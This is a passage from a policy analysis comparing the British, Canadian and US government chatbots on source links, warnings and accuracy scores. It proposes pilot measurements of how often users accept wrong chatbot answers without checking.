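The three services make different choices about how to encourage checking, but they share the same gap in what they have published.

| | GOV.UK Chat | AI Answers | America.gov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | GOV.UK guidance | Canadian government websites | About 29,000 US government websites |
| Links | Pages used for the answer, offered for checking | One link, under "Check your answer and take the next step" | Official pages behind each answer |
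| Warning | Opening messages encourage users to double-check | Notice under each answer | None mentioned in launch reports |
| Clarifying questions | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Length | Not reported | About four sentences, three questions | Not reported |
| Official accuracy score | 90% | 96.7% | None reported |
| Share of users opening links | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Suppose two chatbots each give 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Users of the first accept 90 of the wrong answers, and users of the second accept 30 because they check the source. Over-reliance is 90% with the first and 30% with the second, even though both chatbots are 90% accurate and 80% of each one's users may know that it can make mistakes. The second might even get lower satisfaction scores, because checking takes time and reveals faults.

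In the pilots, satisfaction tracked the quality of answers poorly. In Canada, positive feedback fell by 23 points while measured accuracy rose. The Experience Office points to more complex topics in the last trial. That may well be the reason, but it would mean that feedback reflects the topic as much as the answer. In Britain, satisfaction in the app pilot was about the same as in 2023, when experts had found the answers not accurate enough. Satisfaction also rose when the Government Digital Service simulated faster responses, although speed doesn't make an answer more correct.

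Reports of time saved have a similar weakness, because the benefit depends on the answers being right. In the first Canadian trial, 22% of the people who gave feedback said they no longer needed to call or visit a government office. If an answer was wrong, a member of staff might have noticed the error during that call or visit.

Awareness of risk is a better measure of reliance, but it isn't enough, as the third British misconception shows. Users who expect to recognise any mistake can correctly say that the chatbot makes mistakes and still act on one they fail to notice.

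### What a pilot could measure

In the app pilot, the Government Digital Service reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions and separately analysed how the 641 users behaved. If it kept both sets of records and can match them, it could calculate how often people opened a link after a right answer and after a wrong one. At 90% accuracy, it would have about 134 wrong answers to examine. The comparison would show whether people check when they most need to, but not what they decided afterwards.

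A pilot could measure users' decisions by adding a few wrong answers to its usability tests. The web pilot's 99 participants each completed five timed tasks. In a future round, one of each person's tasks could include a chatbot answer with a mistake copied from those reviewers had found. For example, participants could read about a pensioner with a £33,000 pension and £3,000 in rental income, see the chatbot's wrong answer, "No", and state whether the pensioner has to repay the winter fuel payment. The researchers would record the decision and whether the person opened the source, then explain the mistake before the session ended.

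If 60% of 99 people accepted the wrong answer, the true rate for similar people would probably be between 50% and 70%. That is precise enough to show whether over-reliance is rare or common, but not to compare two similar designs. The other four tasks would show how often people rejected right answers. A second group using the ordinary pages would show whether people made more mistakes with the chatbot than when they read the pages themselves.

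People in a test session have no money at stake, so a pilot should also follow some real users. When reviewers find a wrong answer, the operator could send the user a correction and ask whether they acted on the answer and whether they checked it first. App users sign in to use GOV.UK Chat, so the operator could ask for permission to contact them. AI Answers would have to ask for contact details separately from the conversation because it blocks personal information in questions.

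This follow-up becomes harder as a chatbot improves. With an error rate of 10%, reviewers must score about 1,000 answers to find 100 wrong ones. At the 3.3% error rate of Canada's last trial, they would need to score about 3,000, nearly every question people asked. Even a small follow-up would help the people it reached, particularly if the correction arrived before a deadline.
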